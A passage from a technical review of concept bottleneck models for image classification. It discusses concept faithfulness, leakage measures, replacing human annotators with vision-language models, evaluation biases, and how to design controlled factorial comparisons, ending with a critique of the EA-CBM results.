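A concept score, hard or soft, can also be wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on images from the target task, regardless of how the class head uses those predictions. Faithfulness and leakage are different properties. In one of their tests, a Post-hoc CBM made no concept errors, yet its trained class head scored 0.56 on a measure of leakage, higher than the 0.41 scored by a model with badly wrong concepts.

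Concept layers can become unfaithful when the concept examples come from a different dataset than the task, as they often do for Post-hoc CBM. "Striped" may mean the same thing in both datasets, but the backbone can map a striped fabric and a striped bird to different regions of its feature space.

The other arises when a vision-language model labels the task's own images and makes consistent mistakes. The table shows both on Elements, the artificial images of coloured shapes, once with a trained class head and once with a class head fixed to the correct rule.

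| What taught the concept layer | Concept accuracy on the task (%) | Trained class head (%) | Fixed class head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, a quarter of labels flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
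| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

None of the failures show up with the trained head. Concept accuracy is a better test, but it also ranks the layers misleadingly. The layer trained on abstract patterns has 77 per cent concept accuracy but fails with the fixed head, while the layer trained on several objects that share a concept works almost perfectly with that head despite a concept accuracy of only 70 per cent.

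The two layers probably make different kinds of mistakes. The first layer learned a direction for each concept that is nearly parallel to the correct one, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, so it probably just has the wrong threshold for deciding that a concept is present. The second layer's directions are wrong, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. Concept accuracy counts both kinds of mistakes equally.

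Rare concepts also distort accuracy. Each picture in Elements has one shape, one colour and one texture. If the 36 classes are all the possible combinations, there must be at least ten concepts, of which three are present in each picture. A model that always answered "absent" would then be right at least 70 per cent of the time. This may explain how the model supervised by Grounding DINO, which rarely detected the shapes' properties, reached 85 per cent accuracy and still failed with the fixed head.

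#### Measuring the shift without concept labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from the theory of domain adaptation to estimate the damage from a change of dataset:

concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the teaching images + d/2 + further terms

The further terms depend on the amount of data and on how well any single concept layer could fit both datasets. They treat these as constant or negligible. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart from the backbone's features. If its error rate is ε, then

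d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, which gives d = 0. If the classifier separates the datasets perfectly, d = 2 and the bound allows any concept error. The test's practical advantage is that it needs no concept labels for the task.

On Elements, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss in concept accuracy from one dataset to another. Between CUB and Broden, a collection of annotated objects and textures, the correlation was above 0.85, but this is weak evidence because it comes from comparing only two datasets, each with itself and with the other. A large d doesn't prove that the concepts fail, because the classifier might separate two datasets by their backgrounds, which are irrelevant to a concept such as stripes.

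#### Random and consistent labelling mistakes

Machine labels avoid the change of dataset, but they still contain the labeller's systematic errors. If a vision-language model marks "boat" in every image that contains water, a concept layer trained on its labels will learn to detect water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for harmless mistakes. With the usual linear concept layers and loss functions, training ends when, for each feature f_j, the average of (prediction − machine label) × f_j is zero. Replacing the machine labels with the true ones turns this average into

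average of (machine label − true label) × f_j

If it is zero for every feature, the concept layer is also the best for the true labels. This requires the labels to be correct or their errors to be unrelated to the backbone's features.

The experiment with flipped labels supports this. Flipping a quarter of the labels barely harmed the concepts. The flips compress the layer's scores, because the average label becomes 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, but they leave the boundary at 0.5. CLIP's mistakes, by contrast, were consistent and lowered concept accuracy to 56 per cent.

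Schmalwasser and colleagues compare labellers by the average strength of the correlation between labelling mistakes and features, where lower is better. They recommend Grounding DINO because it scores 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. These differences are small, and the fixed-head results rank the labellers in the opposite order, with accuracy of 4 per cent for Grounding DINO, 54 per cent for CLIP and 78 per cent for DINOv3. The correlation can show that mistakes are systematic, but by itself it seems a poor guide to choosing a labeller.

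The cosine similarity apparently depends on the training method as well as on the concepts, so it isn't reliable for comparing Post-hoc CBM with Label-free CBM. It is 0.02 both for the layer trained on randomly flipped labels, which detects concepts with 98 per cent accuracy, and for the layer trained using Grounding DINO.

### Replacing human annotators with vision-language models

Elements is artificial, and Grounding DINO was not built for it. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared human and machine supervision on three datasets with human concept labels:

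- Shapes3d contains rendered scenes with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes. The task is to decide whether the object is a red pill.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair". The task is to predict whether the person is labelled male or female.
- CUB contains the 200 bird species, with 112 concepts.

All models used the same concept list on each dataset, which removes one of the main confounds in published tables. Debole and colleagues first checked the annotators against the human labels. Precision falls when an annotator marks concepts that are absent, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are present.

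| Annotator | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

CLIP did poorly on every dataset, even though Debole and colleagues fitted its threshold for each concept to human labels. If the macro averages they report weight "present" and "absent" equally, as is usual, guessing would score about 0.5 on faces and birds, and CLIP scores only slightly higher than that on birds. Every annotator did poorly on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered scenes look too different from the annotators' training images.

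Debole and colleagues then trained five CBMs. One learned from the human labels, and another, which they call Naïve, learned from LLaVA's answers to a yes-or-no question about each concept. The other three were LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. In the table, the class score is F1, which combines precision and recall, and the concept score is what they describe as the area under the ROC curve. Higher is better for both.

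| Model (source of concept labels) | Shapes3d: class, concepts | CelebA: class, concepts | CUB: class, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM (humans) | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| Naïve (LLaVA) | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.43 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |

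The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because both models fine-tune a ResNet-18 and differ mainly in whether the concept labels came from humans or LLaVA. Switching from human labels to LLaVA's causes a loss that class accuracy alone would barely show. On CelebA, the class score stays at 0.95 while the concept score falls from 0.75 to 0.51. On birds, the class score falls by only 0.03, but the concept score falls by more than half.

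The other rows are harder to interpret. On Shapes3d and CelebA, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM use a frozen CLIP backbone, so they differ from the human-labelled model in backbone as well as labels. On birds, LaBo and Label-free CBM both have a concept score of 0.25, but their class scores are 0.27 and 0.68. Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's low class score to its backbone, the only one not trained on bird species. LaBo also has a more restricted class head.

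Label-free CBM, which learned from CLIP, reproduces CLIP's mistakes almost unchanged. Label-free CBM's concept scores on the three datasets are 0.31, 0.41 and 0.25, close to CLIP's own 0.30, 0.38 and 0.25.

#### What a concept score of 0.17 means

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0.17 would mean that the model scores the image without the concept higher in 83 per cent of pairs, so reversing its scores would make it a good detector. It seems unlikely that so many models are this consistently wrong.

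The figures look more like areas under the precision-recall curve. On that measure, guessing scores only as high as the share of images that have the concept. Every Shapes3d image has five of the 42 concepts (a floor colour, a wall colour, an object colour, a size and a shape), so guessing would score 0.12, and all five models would be above it. If this is right, the order of the models stands, but their concepts are less bad than they appear. Debole and colleagues stress that no machine-supervised model gets much above 0.5 on CelebA, but 0.5 would then have no special meaning.

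#### The suspiciously good bird labels

Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 on birds is also strange, since it gets only 0.56 on faces. Debole and colleagues credit accurate annotation for VLG-CBM's good concepts on CUB, the bird dataset. But CUB's species-level labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time, so annotations based only on the photograph should differ from the species-level labels more often than Grounding DINO's do.

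Class labels may have helped Grounding DINO through VLG-CBM's class-specific prompts. If those prompts' concept lists came from the human species labels, Grounding DINO had few chances to name a wrong concept. LLaVA's question template also has a slot for the class name. Debole and colleagues don't report a version without class information, so their bird results can't establish that either annotator recognises the concepts by sight.

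#### A leakage measure that follows class accuracy

Debole and colleagues measure leakage differently from Alshami and colleagues. They sort the concepts from least to most related to the class and train two linear classifiers on the first few, one using the true concept labels and the other using the model's concept scores. Then they add the next concept and repeat. Leakage is how much better the second classifier predicts the class on average, scaled so that the maximum is 1. If the scores for "wearing hat" and "oval face" predict the male or female label much better than the true concept labels do, the scores contain information beyond those two concepts.

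On CelebA, leakage was 0.99 for the LLaVA model, 0.92 for VLG-CBM, 0.53 for Label-free CBM, 0.42 for LaBo and 0.41 for the human-labelled CBM. On birds, the human-labelled model leaked most, at 0.10, and all the others had 0.02 or less.

Debole and colleagues caution that a model with poor class accuracy will usually show little leakage on this measure, because its concept scores must predict the class better than the true concepts do. Across the 25 bird models they trained, leakage and class score had a rank correlation of 0.97. On birds, the measure therefore adds little to the class score, so the bird result doesn't mean that machine labels prevent leakage.

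### Who marks the test

Tests against human labels favour models trained on those labels. CelebA's concepts include subjective ones such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young". A CBM trained on the annotators' labels can learn how large a nose had to be for them to call it big, whereas LLaVA, without that training, can't. This may account for some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.51, and some of the LLaVA answers counted as errors may be defensible. It can't explain the results on Shapes3d, where concepts such as wall colour aren't subjective.

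Species-level bird labels have the same effect. A machine annotator is marked wrong for correctly reporting a hidden wing pattern as absent, while a model that has learned the attributes listed for each species is marked right. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found systematic labelling mistakes by all three of their annotators on birds, but they counted any disagreement with the human labels as the machine's mistake. The SUB images remove the advantage of learning each species' listed attributes, and the models trained on human labels did badly on them.

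Some researchers avoid human labels by using a vision-language model to score how well each selected concept matches the image. In the tests of Yamaguchi and colleagues, Z-CBM scored highest only with its own, much larger phrase bank. A larger bank is almost certain to contain a closer match. The test also favours Z-CBM's selection rule, which starts from the phrases closest to the image. A similarity test can also miss errors common to the scoring model and the model being tested. For example, if both associate water with boats, "boat" will score well on an image of an empty lake.

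#### Heat maps and rankings

Alshami and colleagues also test whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image. An attribution method produces a heat map of the pixels that raise the score, and the test measures the share of the heat inside the annotated region:

localisation = heat inside the region / total heat

Which model scores best depends on the attribution method used to produce the heat maps. On birds, MCBM comes last of six models with Grad-CAM (0.26) but ties for first with Input×Gradient (0.29). The same reversal happens on Pascal-Part, a dataset of labelled object parts. Across all six models, the rankings from the two methods have a correlation of −0.03 on birds and −0.37 on Pascal-Part.

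Scores from different datasets aren't comparable either. Heat spread evenly over an image would get a score equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers, which is 0.5 per cent for a car's side mirror in PartImageNet. For birds, the regions appear to outline the whole animal, so heat on the head would count as correct for "brown wing".

#### Why CBM-Bench has two separate halves

CBM-Bench also tests five models that don't use human concept labels, including DN-CBM. They differ from the six supervised models in almost every way, so the two groups are hard to compare.

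| | Supervised models | Models without concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14, DINO-CLIP ViT-B/16 or ResNet-50, depending on the model |
| Heat maps | Grad-CAM for most results | A method for transformers, or the model's own maps |
| Concepts tested | The annotated ones | Whatever the model discovered |
| Tests only for this group | Localisation, leakage, purity, altered birds | Mixed meanings, overlap between dictionary entries |

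Supervised models and models that discover their own concepts both get a score for semantic coherence, which measures whether a concept's heat maps highlight similar things in different images. Alshami and colleagues calculate it from images that truly contain the concept for supervised models, and from images in which the model activates the concept for the others. If a supervised model misses the crest in half of the images that contain one, those images still count towards its score, but images missed by a model that discovered the concept itself do not. The two scores therefore can't be ranked together, and Alshami and colleagues don't do so.

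In the second half, two measures of whether a concept responds to several unrelated things disagree. One uses a vision-language model to describe the regions that activate a concept, then measures how varied the descriptions are. The other groups the regions by visual similarity, using DINOv2 features. The first ranks the models CFM and MSAE among the worst, and the second ranks them best.

Alshami and colleagues prefer the visual measure, which they introduced. They asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts, and the visual measure had a correlation of 0.51 with these judgements, compared with 0.18 for the description-based measure. They also replaced DINOv2 with two other image encoders. CFM and MSAE stayed ahead when the threshold for "several things" was low, but some rankings changed at higher thresholds.

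## How to design a controlled comparison

Alshami and colleagues present their scores as a profile of each model rather than a ranking. A profile is a sensible way to describe models that differ in almost everything, but it can't show whether one way of computing concept scores is better than another. To test that, a researcher needs an experiment that changes only the concept layer. A study that compares complete systems needs to report all the ways they differ.

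### What both models must share

To compare two ways of computing concept scores, a researcher should give both models the same:

- backbone, down to the exact weights, because two versions of ViT-H/14 with different pretraining gave Z-CBM accuracies 5.6 points apart
- training images and labels, because class labels alone were worth 24 points to Z-CBM on average
- concept set, or at least its length if a method finds its own concepts, because longer lists raise accuracy even when the concepts are random
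- number of concepts per decision, capped by NEC or a similar count, because a head with hundreds of concepts can rebuild the backbone's features from nonsense
- class head, in both form and training, because a dense head can use small differences in many scores that a sparse head has to ignore
- tuning budget and validation data, because the best of fifty attempts usually beats the best of five
- test images and classes, because a class is much easier to recognise for a model that trained on labelled examples of it

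Tuning is the hardest of these to match, since a finished table doesn't show how many settings each team tried. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, measured its effect on classifiers that adapt CLIP using a few labelled images per class. These classifiers have no concepts. They represent each class by a blend of two vectors:

class vector = λ × average of the labelled images + (1 − λ) × text vector of the class

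Researchers often choose λ using extra labelled images, and sometimes using the test images themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately used the test images to find out how well a blend could do. When they instead chose λ by leaving out one of the few labelled images at a time, accuracy was within 0.9 points of the test-tuned version. An advantage of 0.9 points is larger than Z-CBM's average lead over zero-shot CLIP. Two linear probes that needed no validation images, CLAP and LP++, still beat the test-tuned blend by 1.9 and 1.5 points on average.

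With very few labels, there may be no single training setting that is fair to both methods. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned a small DINOv2 on satellite images with one labelled image per class. Nine combinations of learning rate and training length gave average accuracies between 42 and 71 per cent, and the best combination changed from one draw of images to the next. They therefore train with several settings and combine the predictions, which gave 70.7 per cent accuracy without any validation images. Two trained CBMs could be compared in the same way, with an equally wide range of settings for each.

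Testing both models on the same classes removes one difference between them, but both still benefit from what the backbone learned about those classes in pretraining. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) describes a procedure that makes CLIP unlearn the test classes before it sees the few labelled examples. This lowered the average accuracy of CoOp, which learns the wording of CLIP's prompts from those examples, from 71.4 to 15.3 per cent. A training-free CBM depends on CLIP's prior knowledge at least as much as CoOp does, so a comparison meant for rare diseases or newly designed products should include classes that web captions seldom name.

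### Crossing the concept layer with the class head

Suppose a team wants to compare two mechanisms. Mechanism A scores each concept by its similarity to the image, as LaBo does. Mechanism B uses a lasso to rebuild the image vector from concepts, as Z-CBM does. Both need only the concepts' text vectors, so both can run on the same CLIP model with the same 1,000 phrases and the same number of concepts per decision. The team runs each mechanism with two class heads, one with weights fixed from text similarities and one that learns its weights from class labels.

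All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Class head fixed from text (%) | Class head trained on labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 52 | 74 |
| Mechanism B | 58 | 72 |
| Backbone without concepts | 60 | 76 |
| Mechanism A with placebo concepts | 15 | 69 |
| Mechanism B with placebo concepts | 41 | 71 |
| Classifier given the true concepts | – | 66 |

B leads A by 6 points when both use a fixed head and trails by 2 when both use a trained head. A paper that reported only A with a trained head and B with a fixed head would show A ahead by 16 points. Training B's head as well would raise its score by 14 points and cut A's lead to 2.

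The statistician Frank Yates introduced the usual terms for such a design, as *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts. The main effect of a factor is the average of its separate effects, and the interaction measures how far the effects fail to add up. In the example:

effect of choosing B, fixed head: 58 − 52 = +6

effect of choosing B, trained head: 72 − 74 = −2

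main effect of choosing B: (6 − 2) / 2 = +2

main effect of training the head: (22 + 14) / 2 = +18

interaction: −2 − 6 = −8

Some authors halve the interaction, so a paper should say which version it uses. The main effect of +2 understates B's advantage for a user without labels and would lead a user with labels to choose the wrong mechanism. When the interaction is this large, a paper should report the four separate accuracies rather than the main effect.

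The other rows are baselines for those accuracies. "Backbone without concepts" is zero-shot classification in the first column and the linear probe in the second, so it shows how much accuracy each bottleneck loses. The placebo rows use random vectors as concepts. With a trained head, B beats its placebo by only 1 point and A by 5, so neither accuracy is much evidence about the concepts. With a fixed head, A beats its placebo by 37 points and B by 17. B is more accurate than A in that column, but it also keeps more of its accuracy when random vectors replace its concepts.

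The last row shows a classifier trained on the true concept labels, which reaches 66 per cent. Both mechanisms exceed this when their heads are trained, which suggests that their scores contain class information beyond the named concepts. The results on PartImageNet were strong evidence of this, because such a classifier reached about 12 per cent there and some CBMs reached over 70. A lead of 6 or 8 points is weaker evidence, because a score can also capture legitimate differences of degree that a yes-or-no label misses.

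Each auxiliary module adds an on/off choice and doubles the number of cells. A projection fitted to CLIP's own predictions, like EZPC's, works with either head, so the team would run all four combinations with and without it. A residual predictor is fitted with class labels, so it belongs only in the second column. Adding it to the first would introduce class labels into the fixed-head condition, which is meant to exclude them.

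Saralajew and colleagues provide a real example of a crossed design. They combined two backbones, ResNet-50 and the patch-based BagNet, with two versions of the concept layer, in which the concepts either share one projection of the features or have one each. They then measured how well a probe could recognise bird species from the concept scores. Separate projections raised its accuracy from 65 to 72 per cent with ResNet-50 and from 21 to 43 with BagNet. Anyone who had tested only ResNet-50 would have found a third of the gain that BagNet shows. (They caution that exchanging the backbone may change more than the patch size, and that their full set of experiments isn't completely crossed.)

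### Seeds and intervals

The accuracies in the trained column depend on the random starting weights and, if labels are few, on which images the team happened to label. The choice of images can have a very large effect. In one test by Luo and colleagues, with one labelled image per class, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy ran from below 50 to above 80 per cent.

It therefore helps to train both mechanisms on the same draws of images and compare them draw by draw. Suppose five draws give the following invented differences between B and A: −1.2, −2.9, −2.1, −0.9 and −2.9 points. Their mean is −2.0 and their standard deviation 0.93, so the 95 per cent interval is

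−2.0 ± 2.78 × 0.93 / √5 = −2.0 ± 1.2

The value 2.78 comes from the t distribution for five draws. If A and B had used different draws, an unlucky set of images could have affected only one of them, and the interval would probably be much wider.

The fixed head has no training randomness, but the test photographs are a sample. Suppose B alone is right on 10 per cent of them and A alone on 4 per cent. With CUB's 5,794 test photographs, the interval for B's 6-point lead is about ±1 point. The trained column has this uncertainty in addition to the variation between draws.

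An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect, with an interval twice as wide if the errors in the four cells are independent and equally large. The team can bootstrap intervals for all the effects at once by drawing test photographs at random with replacement, recomputing every cell and effect, and repeating this a few thousand times. With several datasets, errors within a dataset tend to be correlated. Li and colleagues handled such dependence with a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups of related results instead of single ones.

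### The objection that full crossing is expensive

Two mechanisms, two heads and three optional modules make 32 combinations, or 64 runs with two seeds each. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five optional changes to a small language model, which also make 32 combinations, by running only half of them.

The half should be balanced. Sengupta kept the 16 combinations with an odd number of changes switched on, so each change is on in eight and off in the other eight, and all 16 contribute to every estimate. The drawback is that some effects can't be separated, which statisticians call aliasing. The measured effect of one change includes any joint effect of the other four, and the measured interaction of two changes includes any joint effect of the other three. More seeds don't help with this. The estimates are useful only if these joint effects are small, which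 is often a reasonable assumption.

One of the five changes, a gate on the attention layers, shows why combinations are worth testing. When Sengupta added only the gate to the basic model, the prediction error fell by 0.019. On average over the 16 combinations, the gate raised the error by 0.002, well within the margin of ±0.004. A researcher running a conventional ablation from the basic model would have recommended the gate. A CBM module could behave the same way. For instance, a teacher that improves a plain CBM might not improve one that already has a residual predictor.

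Running a second seed was also worthwhile. Before repeating any run, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, and this estimate turned out to be about six times too high. At first, only three of the five changes stood out from the noise, but after the repeats a fourth, extra normalisation, did too.

Running only half the combinations is riskier when there are only four switches. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment that used eight of 16 combinations, then added the one that looked most promising because the eight didn't include it. Eight runs provide more information than removing one part at a time, which can't detect two parts that help only together. But with eight runs, each interaction between two switches can't be separated from another such interaction. In a CBM experiment with two modules,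 the team couldn't tell the interaction between mechanism and head from the interaction between the two modules. The team should run all 16 combinations, since the interaction between mechanism and head is the main thing it wants to know.

The runs can also take little compute if the backbone is frozen, because the team computes the features once, stores them and then trains only small layers. This let Li and colleagues run 4,800 combinations of dataset, backbone, number of labels, seed and prompt. The objection that controlled comparisons take too much compute is much stronger for models that train part of the backbone.

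### Comparing complete systems

A museum choosing between complete systems needs to know what each one requires to reach its accuracy, so a table for such readers should list those requirements for every system.

- Labels: the number of class labels, concept labels and region annotations, including those in the validation set and any that the system looks up at test time.
- Outside models: the name, version and role of every pretrained model, including annotators and teachers that no longer run once training is over.
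- Fitting cost: computing hours, annotation fees and the number of tuning runs.
- Test-time cost: milliseconds per image on named hardware, and the memory for stored data such as a phrase bank.

The table should also mark figures that come from other papers. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the originally published values for a baseline, even though the researchers retrained it as a check, and describes this as standard practice. Tapli and colleagues also copied their figures for LaBo and Label-free CBM. Copying saves computing time, but a copied figure reflects the backbone, tuning and data split of the original experiment.

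Published weights can also hide supervision. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) raises this concern about TaskRes, a CLIP adapter whose developers shared improved starting weights but not the code that produced them. Without that code, outsiders could not check whether the weights had been tuned in a way that indirectly used the test set.

A graph of accuracy against the number of labelled images per class is a fair way to compare complete systems. *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation* (2024) includes such graphs for 11 datasets, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled images per class. A system that uses no labels appears as a horizontal line. Suppose a museum wants to classify 200 species, and the curve of a trained CBM crosses that line at four images per class. By using the training-free model, the museum avoids labelling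 about 800 photographs, but if it has more labels than that, it is better off training. The axis should count labels, including those on validation images, rather than trained parameters, because some training-free methods in those graphs, such as Tip-Adapter, compare each new image with labelled ones.

### Systems that can't be matched

Some methods can't be run in every cell of a crossed design. Suppose mechanism B works only with CLIP, while A works with CLIP and DINOv2. The team can compare A and B on CLIP, then run A on DINOv2 to see how much the stronger backbone adds, but it can't assume that B would gain the same amount. If two methods have no backbone in common, the team can compare each with an ordinary classifier on its own features, as in the table for U-F²-CBM and DN-CBM, though a one-point drop from 96 per cent is not equivalent to a one-point drop from 76 per cent.

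CBVLM has no trainable class head, but a researcher could save its answers about the concepts and train a linear head on them, then train the same kind of head on another model's concept scores. This would compare the two models' concept detection. The complete CBVLM would go in the table of systems.

If two methods need concept lists of different lengths, the team can lengthen both lists until accuracy levels off, which happened at about 300 concepts in tests by Gong and colleagues. Testing each method with a placebo list as long as its real one then shows how much of its accuracy comes from length alone.

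Artificial data can fill some of the remaining gaps. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides generators for labelled datasets in which the researcher chooses the concepts and controls the quality of the annotations. If a CBM fails on such data even with a complete concept list and perfect labels, the architecture is the cause. A ranking on artificial data may not hold for photographs, as Grounding DINO's trouble with coloured shapes has shown.

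#### Does matching handicap a method?

Even where matching is possible, it can remove the conditions a method was built for. A similar dispute concerns methods that adapt CLIP to unlabelled test images. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave all of them the same pretrained models, prompts and image augmentation where possible, but kept each method's recommended settings. On ten datasets with CLIP ResNet-50, an early method, TPT, averaged 57.8 per cent. Six later methods that also adapt to one image at a time scored between 55.8 and 57.4, so their apparent progress over TPT disappeared.

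Part of that result may come from the matching, because every method had to use a single prompt. When Sheng and colleagues allowed several prompts on a texture dataset, one of the later methods, ZERO, gained 3.1 points, while plain CLIP gained 0.9. They also left out methods that need a language model or other outside resources, so their benchmark can't show whether those resources are worth having. Recommended settings aren't always fair either, since they may suit only the backbone the developers chose them on, as may have happened to Z-CBM on ResNet-50.

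The best approach is to run the comparison twice, once with everything matched and once with each method's preferred prompts, vocabulary and settings, chosen within the same tuning budget. If the ranking changes, the choice of prompts, vocabulary or settings is part of what makes a method work.

### A recent table put to the test

In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare their model, EA-CBM, with twelve other CBMs in one of the more careful tables in this literature. All the models start from CLIP ViT-L/14 and use the same data splits. The table groups the other twelve into label-free, concept-supervised and spatial models, and it includes a linear probe. Most results are averages over three runs.

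EA-CBM scores every concept at each of 16 × 16 positions in the image and averages the scores. During training, it uses annotations that mark where each concept appears. Three extra objectives train it to match each concept to the features of its marked region, to score the concept high inside that region and low outside it, and to lower the score when that region is removed from the image but not when another part is.

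Yan and colleagues report that EA-CBM beats the linear probe by 1.5 to 15.9 points on all six datasets with region annotations. But EA-CBM also trains the last block of the backbone, which the probe doesn't, so the two models have the same architecture but different weights. We can estimate how much this matters from an ablation by Yan and colleagues. The table below gives accuracies from single runs.

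| Dataset | Linear probe (%) | EA-CBM (%) | EA-CBM, backbone frozen (%) | EA-CBM, no region objectives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 95.0 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| MonuMAI (building styles) | 88.2 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 91.9 |
| FunnyBirds (synthetic birds) | 78.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 94.6 |
| CUB (bird species) | 84.4 | 85.9 | 75.5 | 86.2 |
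| CelebA (faces) | 39.1 | 41.2 | 41.4 | 40.9 |
| Average | 78.5 | 83.3 | 78.0 | 83.2 |

EA-CBM leads the probe by an average of 4.8 points when its last block is trained, but trails it by 0.5 points when the backbone is frozen. With a frozen backbone, its largest lead on any dataset is 3 points, and it trails on MonuMAI by only three of 321 test images and on CUB by 8.9 points. The region objectives, which are the new idea, change average accuracy by 0.2 points. Training the last block therefore accounts for the accuracy lead over the probe.

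The same is true of how well the model predicts concepts, which Yan and colleagues measure with mean average precision. This metric is high when images that contain a concept score higher than images that don't. The full EA-CBM comes first on all six datasets, but with a frozen backbone it falls behind the best of the other CBMs on every one, by 2.4 to 32 points.

Freezing the last block may handicap EA-CBM in the way just described. EA-CBM has only one linear filter per concept, so it has little room to adapt if the last block isn't trained, and it reads CLIP's features for separate image positions instead of the summary vector that the probe uses. The fairer control would be to train the last block for an ordinary linear classifier too. If that classifier beat EA-CBM, the bottleneck would account for the difference. A full run of EA-CBM took between 0.3 and 4.6 hours on one consumer graphics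 card, so adding this control would have been practical.

The evidence for better localisation is much stronger. For this test, Yan and colleagues find the peak of each concept's heat map, place a window around it that covers 16 per cent of the image, and count a hit if the window touches the annotated region. (On CUB, it has to contain an annotated point.)

| Dataset | Best other CBM (%) | EA-CBM (%) | EA-CBM, backbone frozen (%) | EA-CBM, no region objectives (%) |
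|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 56.0 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 39.9 |
| Pascal-Part | 59.5 | 89.7 | 87.9 | 35.6 |
| MonuMAI | 64.5 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 49.2 |
| FunnyBirds | 88.2 | 99.6 | 95.7 | 33.2 |
| CUB | 56.2 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 17.8 |
| CelebA | 91.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 64.8 |

Here the backbone hardly matters and the region objectives matter a lot. Without them, EA-CBM is worse than the best other CBM on every dataset, so the architecture alone doesn't explain its success. But the objectives use region masks as extra labels, and of the twelve other models, only PGCM also trained on them. The test also scores EA-CBM on essentially the same heat map that the objectives shape during training, so it is close to the training task. The results show that training on region annotations makes a CBM's heat map highlight the right regions. They don't show that EA-CBM uses such annotations better than another spatial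 CBM would, which Yan and colleagues could test by adding the same objectives to one.

For a user choosing a complete system, region annotations may be worth the effort. Yan and colleagues found that annotating 5 per cent of the training images was enough to give EA-CBM better localisation than every other model. On CUB, annotating that share, 200 photographs, raised the hit rate from 17.8 to 81.7 per cent with no loss of class accuracy.

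The design still lacks a frozen backbone without region objectives, which is needed to calculate how backbone training and region objectives interact. The results on CLIP ResNet-50 suggest that interactions are not negligible in this table. On CUB, EA-CBM leads ProtoCBM, its closest rival in accuracy, by 0.4 points with ViT-L/14 but trails it by 14.6 with ResNet-50, although both models train the last stage of the ResNet. On PACO-LVIS, the same change of backbone increases EA-CBM's lead from 0.4 points to 19.2. Tuning may also contribute to these differences. With ResNet-50 on CUB, the original CBM gets 3.5 per cent when trained jointly and 60.3 when trained in separate steps. The joint training run evidently failed, so its result is not evidence about joint training as a method.
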